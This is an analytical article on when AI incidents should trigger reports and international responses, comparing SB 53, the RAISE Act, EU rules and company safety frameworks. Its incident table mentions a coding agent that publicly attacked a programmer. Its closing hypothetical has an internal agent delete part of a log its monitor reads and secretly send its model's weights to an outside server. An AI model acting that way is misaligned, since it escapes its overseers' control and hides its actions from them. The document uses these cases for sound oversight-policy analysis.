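7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness other systems or countries share?

An incident falls into one of three groups: "escalate" (countries need to coordinate), "alert" (they should share information or offer support) or "discard" (no international response). For each incident, Gomez and her co-authors asked whether the criteria would have triggered escalation, at which step, and on what evidence at the time. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome changed.

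| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Met a condition for immediate escalation |
| Users made sexualised images of real people with the chatbot Grok | Escalate | Severe when assessed together |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
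| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Severe when assessed together |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | Warning sign without severe harm |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| "Failed escalation of credible risk signal" | Discard | AI not a cause |
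| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns | Escalate | Linked incidents, cross-border spread and irreversible effects |
| A Russian-linked network planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | The same |

The "failed escalation" is OpenAI's decision not to alert police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The criteria excluded it because ChatGPT was a possible way to detect the danger, not a cause of it. That is reasonable for a framework about international responses, although the case might qualify if, as Mother Jones reports, ChatGPT helped the attacker build weapons. But the case also shows a gap in the laws, which cover harm that AI models cause but not dangers that users reveal to them.

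### Four faults in the triggers

Gomez and her co-authors conclude that current rules have four design faults that make them miss incidents.

Some rules require a report only after harm is confirmed, even when the company can see only the hazard. A developer may discover that someone has stolen its model's weights without learning what the thief did with them, while its government may see the damage without knowing about the theft. Gomez and her co-authors would require a report before any harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely otherwise, and nobody can see both the hazard and its consequences. They describe SB 53 as covering stolen weights that lead to death, injury or property damage, but that wording comes from its section on whistleblowers. The definition that governs companies' reports omits property damage, so the gap in reporting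 is larger than they say.

One proposal for reporting AI incidents borrows from the International Health Regulations, under which a country must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new type of human influenza. For most other outbreaks, officials answer four questions, on matters such as severity and the risk of spread, and notify if at least two answers are yes. A list of events that must always be reported saves time and prevents officials from talking themselves out of an embarrassing report. However, a laboratory can identify smallpox with near certainty, and there is no comparable test for whether a developer has lost control of an AI agent. The theft of a model's weights would suit such a list better, because it is a definite event that nobody can undo.

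Other triggers apply to each incident separately, so they don't capture harm that accumulates. At its peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Any one of them might score 2 or 3 for severity, but Gomez and her co-authors score them 4 or 5 together. They borrow this approach from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the EU's law on technology failures at banks and other financial firms. DORA combines incidents that share a root cause. If the same faulty software causes three outages at a bank, each affecting a different 4% of its customers, no single outage exceeds DORA's 10% threshold, but together they reach 12%.

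A rule like this might have helped OpenAI connect its three reports of agents misusing the same package service. But it works only if someone records each incident and identifies the cause. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, add that combining incidents across companies would require common definitions and agreements to share data. Even combining incidents this way would not have caught some state influence campaigns, because they left no trace in any developer's systems.

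Some thresholds are also hard to apply. One of the EU's categories is the "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", which an engineer cannot check from a log. SB 53's figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion are clear but very high. A data breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people would fall below both. DORA's thresholds, such as an outage of more than 24 hours or a loss above €100,000, are easier to use and much lower.

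The last fault is that every rule applies to separate events, while some harm is continuous. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania. If that counts as an incident, the reporting requirement is always triggered, and if it doesn't, regulators get no report. Gomez and her co-authors would have companies agree on categories of harm, monitor them continuously and report abnormal increases, as banks do with fraud losses. With 500,000 cases a week, random variation would be only about 700 if the cases were independent, so even a 1% rise would stand out. But growth in users or a change in how OpenAI counts them could produce the same rise, and a company that set its own baseline could treat a bad situation as normal.

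### What a walkthrough can show

Gomez and her co-authors designed the criteria, chose the incidents and applied the criteria to them. They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged differently, and some of their results were borderline. They report that neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any single category of harm, and that their scale has no way to add up scores across categories, but they still classed both as severe enough to escalate. The two Russian cases also overlap, because both include the same entry in the AI Incident Database.

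A more basic problem is that the test included no harmless events, so it could not measure false alarms. A rule that escalated everything would have caught every incident on the list. As with OpenAI's revised criteria for police referrals, a fairer test would mix in harmless cases and use outside assessors. Gomez and her co-authors propose exercises with a wider group, which would at least show whether different people reach the same answers.

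### The risk of too many reports

Lower thresholds could overwhelm regulators with trivial reports, as has happened in banking. Many countries fine banks that fail to report suspicious transactions. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts showed that if the fines are too high, banks report transactions they hardly suspect to protect themselves, which makes it harder for investigators to find the important ones. He found American evidence consistent with this. American financial firms now file more than 4 million suspicious transaction reports a year.

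Data protection has had a milder version of the problem. In May 2018 the EU's privacy law introduced a 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches, after which Britain's regulator was taking about 500 calls a week. It said that in about a third of them, the caller then decided they did not need to report the breach.

The AI laws create a similar incentive, since they punish companies for failing to report but not for reporting unnecessarily. For now, though, too few reports seem a bigger danger than too many. Few companies develop frontier models, and if ten developers each sent one report a day and each report took two hours to read, a regulator would need only about four full-time staff. Developers also have strong reasons not to report, because a report may damage their reputation or help someone sue them. Gomez and colleagues argue that the companies that can see most hazards have the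 least incentive to report them, and they found no binding AI rule that requires reports of near misses.

### What companies promise in their own frameworks

Whether anyone escalates an event below the legal thresholds depends on the company's own safety framework, a published policy for managing severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 such frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%.

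Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. xAI's framework, for example, lists steps that the company "may" take if it learns of an imminent threat, so it could take none of them without breaking its commitment. Most companies also scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which would often include unexplained anomalies.

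Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a company that promises less faces less risk of a fine. Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is still legally unclear. Their scores measure what companies had written by December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and a company may do more in practice than its framework requires.

### One ambiguous anomaly under each rule

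Suppose a large American developer has signed the EU's code and has users in New York and Europe. On a Monday, staff notice that an agent doing routine coding inside the company has deleted part of a log that its monitor reads, then sent a file to an outside server. The agent may just have been freeing disk space and making a backup, and staff think there is a 5% chance that it was hiding something. A week later, the agent's recorded reasoning suggests that it probably hid the transfer and that the file probably contained some of its model's weights. In the third week, staff confirm both. Nobody is known to have been hurt.

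| Rule | First day: 5% suspicion | Second week: probable | Third week: confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No report | Probably no report | Report within 15 days, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act | No report | Report within 72 hours, on the same condition | Report already due, on the same condition |
| EU AI Act | No report | Probably no report | Probably no report, unless the theft counts as serious harm to property |
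| EU code of practice | No report | Report within 5 days | Report already due |
| Federal demand | Unclear | Disclose immediately | Disclose immediately |

If missing a real problem is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, someone should pass on a suspicion once it reaches 1%, so a 5% suspicion is well above the threshold. But the company does not have to tell any state or European authority on the first day, and telling one that early might not achieve much. For example, SB 53 directs California's Office of Emergency Services to review reports and allows it to forward them, but gives it no power to stop a model.

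At 5%, the warning first needs to reach someone inside the company who can pause the agent. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for employees who work on these risks. An employee can use it if she believes in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the company itself has no duty to tell the state about such a danger. The company must update the employee every month and share the disclosures with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, so a warning she sends in January might not reach the directors until the end of March.
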